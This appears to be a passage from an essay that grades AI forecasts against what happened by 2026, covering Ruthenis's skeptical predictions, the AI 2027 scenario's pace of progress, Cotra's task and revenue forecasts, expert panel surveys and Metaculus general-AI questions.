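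His prediction about discoveries has held up worst. In August 2026 Cotra counted more than a dozen open questions in mathematics that AI agents had answered in recent months, with computer-checked proofs that are valid even if the examples were cherry-picked. Ruthenis had written that if AI solved mathematics, he wouldn't know what to expect and the rest of his predictions might be invalid. AI hasn't solved mathematics, but it is much closer to doing so than he expected.

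His argument about messy tasks was stronger. He pointed out that benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and quick feedback, which ordinary work lacks. Cotra's own checks support this. As of August 2026, she knew of no AI that had organized a wedding from beginning to end, although couples would pay for that service. She attributed this to poor reliability and judgement. She also couldn't find a documented case of an AI planning a child's birthday party.

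Ruthenis was less accurate about games. He had noted that agents playing games got stuck and escaped only by accident. One reader complained that the achievements he said would change his mind, such as finishing a Pokémon game at the first attempt, were so demanding that a model capable of them would practically be general AI already. Another asked why Pokémon would require general AI. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after several months of play, and in June a newer Anthropic model finished a remake of it in about 50 hours. Neither model is generally intelligent by most definitions, so the second reader was right to doubt that Pokémon required general AI.

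Ruthenis also expected the evidence to settle the matter in his favour by the end of 2025, and it clearly didn't. His main claim remains open, because he expects general AI to come from a different approach, probably in the 2030s. The April 2025 essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* relied partly on models' near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles. Within a year the best models were scoring above 70%, so that part of the argument no longer holds, but the forecast could easily still come true.

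### How fast is AI 2027 coming true?

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2027 its AI systems take over programming, then the rest of AI research, and become far more intelligent than people by the end of the year. The story includes enough numerical predictions that its authors could later grade it.

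In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace of progress for each number in the story. If AI took twelve months to make the progress that the story allotted to six, the pace was 50%. They put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%.

| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
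| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

That figure depends heavily on how the results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade 15 of the story's numbers, seven of which were about computing power. To keep computing power from dominating, they averaged within each category first, which gave a pace between 58% and 66%. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75%, and the median was 84%.

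One of the most important measures for judging *AI 2027* is the 80% time horizon, the length of programming task that an AI model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown in the graph published with *AI 2027*. However, the graph contained an error, and the horizon grew at 104% of the pace that the forecasting model behind it should have produced.

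The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In 2025, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial and found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the trial, which came out after *AI 2027*, led the project to conclude that it had set the starting point too high. The project now thought that AI was helping researchers at the end of 2025 only about as much as it had originally estimated for the beginning.

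Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, graded the story again in August and found a pace of 70% to 90%, with 75% as their central figure. AI did progress quickly in the first half of 2026, but they had also removed some old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow. The rise from 65% to 75% is also no larger than the difference made by the choice of average in February.

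At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, so the takeover of research would begin in late 2027. The authors moved that date to mid-2028 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. At 75% of the pace, they now expect AI to automate programming in mid-2027 if nothing else changes.

*AI 2027* is unusual in claiming that progress will become many times faster once AI does the research, which no one can check until then. Its chapters for 2025 and early 2026 mostly extend existing trends, which its authors were well placed to do. The 75% pace is good evidence about those early chapters, but none of these grades tests the claim about faster progress.

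Some of the story's political forecasts also failed. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them large amounts of computing power, but Lifland and colleagues see no sign of that. They describe their forecast of rising public concern about AI as their biggest error, since opinion polls showed almost no increase. Respondents to AI Digest's survey had made the same mistake.

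*AI 2027* wasn't quite its authors' median forecast. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time it came out, their rough median for an AI that could outdo the best programmers was 2028, and Lifland's own was 2030. It would therefore be unfair to say they were proved wrong if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, although the title makes that criticism predictable.

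Forecasters often grade their own predictions. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) scores ten forecasts that its team made in 2025 as two hits, three misses and five "partials", and advises readers to be suspicious of the partials. The team was right 20% of the time if the partials count as misses, and 70% if they count as hits.

### Forecasts for 2026 and later

In January 2026 Cotra listed ten tasks in five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of the five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. In August she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she thought AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, and several systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. Logistics and video were roughly on track.

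She doesn't think this means she should bring forward her dates for more extreme events by the same proportion. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI.

Her revenue forecast already looks too low for the second year running. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $110 billion a year in December 2026, with a one in five chance of more than $300 billion. By the end of July Anthropic alone had passed $65 billion, according to a source quoted in Reuters' "Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says". In August The Business Times reported more than $40 billion for OpenAI. She also forecast that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would be 169 by December, and the September score of 167 suggests that this forecast will be about right.

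The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Models have already reached 33%. The institute cautions that the two figures may refer to different sets of problems, so the gap could be smaller than it looks, but it thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

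The panel's long-range dates are much later than those of AI Digest's respondents. The institute's "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026) gives medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that general AI arrives this century. Under its demanding definition, general AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

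The panel also forecast when AI would surpass superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters' accuracy in 2024. The superforecasters expected this by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of the same superforecasters thought it wouldn't mean much. Many of the questions are about weather, sport and share prices, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. New AI systems also take the test every two weeks, so one could eventually pass by luck. These objections are sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making them because it sells superforecasters' services.

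The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, even as scores on most benchmarks rose. On 26 July 2026, the median was 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters.

The wording of the question explains some of this. A single system has to do well on school mathematics and a test of common-sense language, learn an old Atari game in under 100 hours of play, and pass a conversation test like the one used for the discontinued Loebner Prize. Language models met the first two standards years ago. Nobody has much reason to test a modern model on all four, so users are partly forecasting when someone will run the tests, as they were partly forecasting when someone would submit the journal paper that Dillon described.

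A date like this also moves later as time passes without the question resolving. If users think the question has a constant 3% chance of resolving each month, the median wait is about 23 months. After a year without a resolution, the median wait is still about 23 months, so the date has moved a year later even though no one has become more pessimistic about AI.

Metaculus has a harder question about the "first general AI system", which must also assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. In February, users gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026). By late July, the median for the harder question was October 2032.
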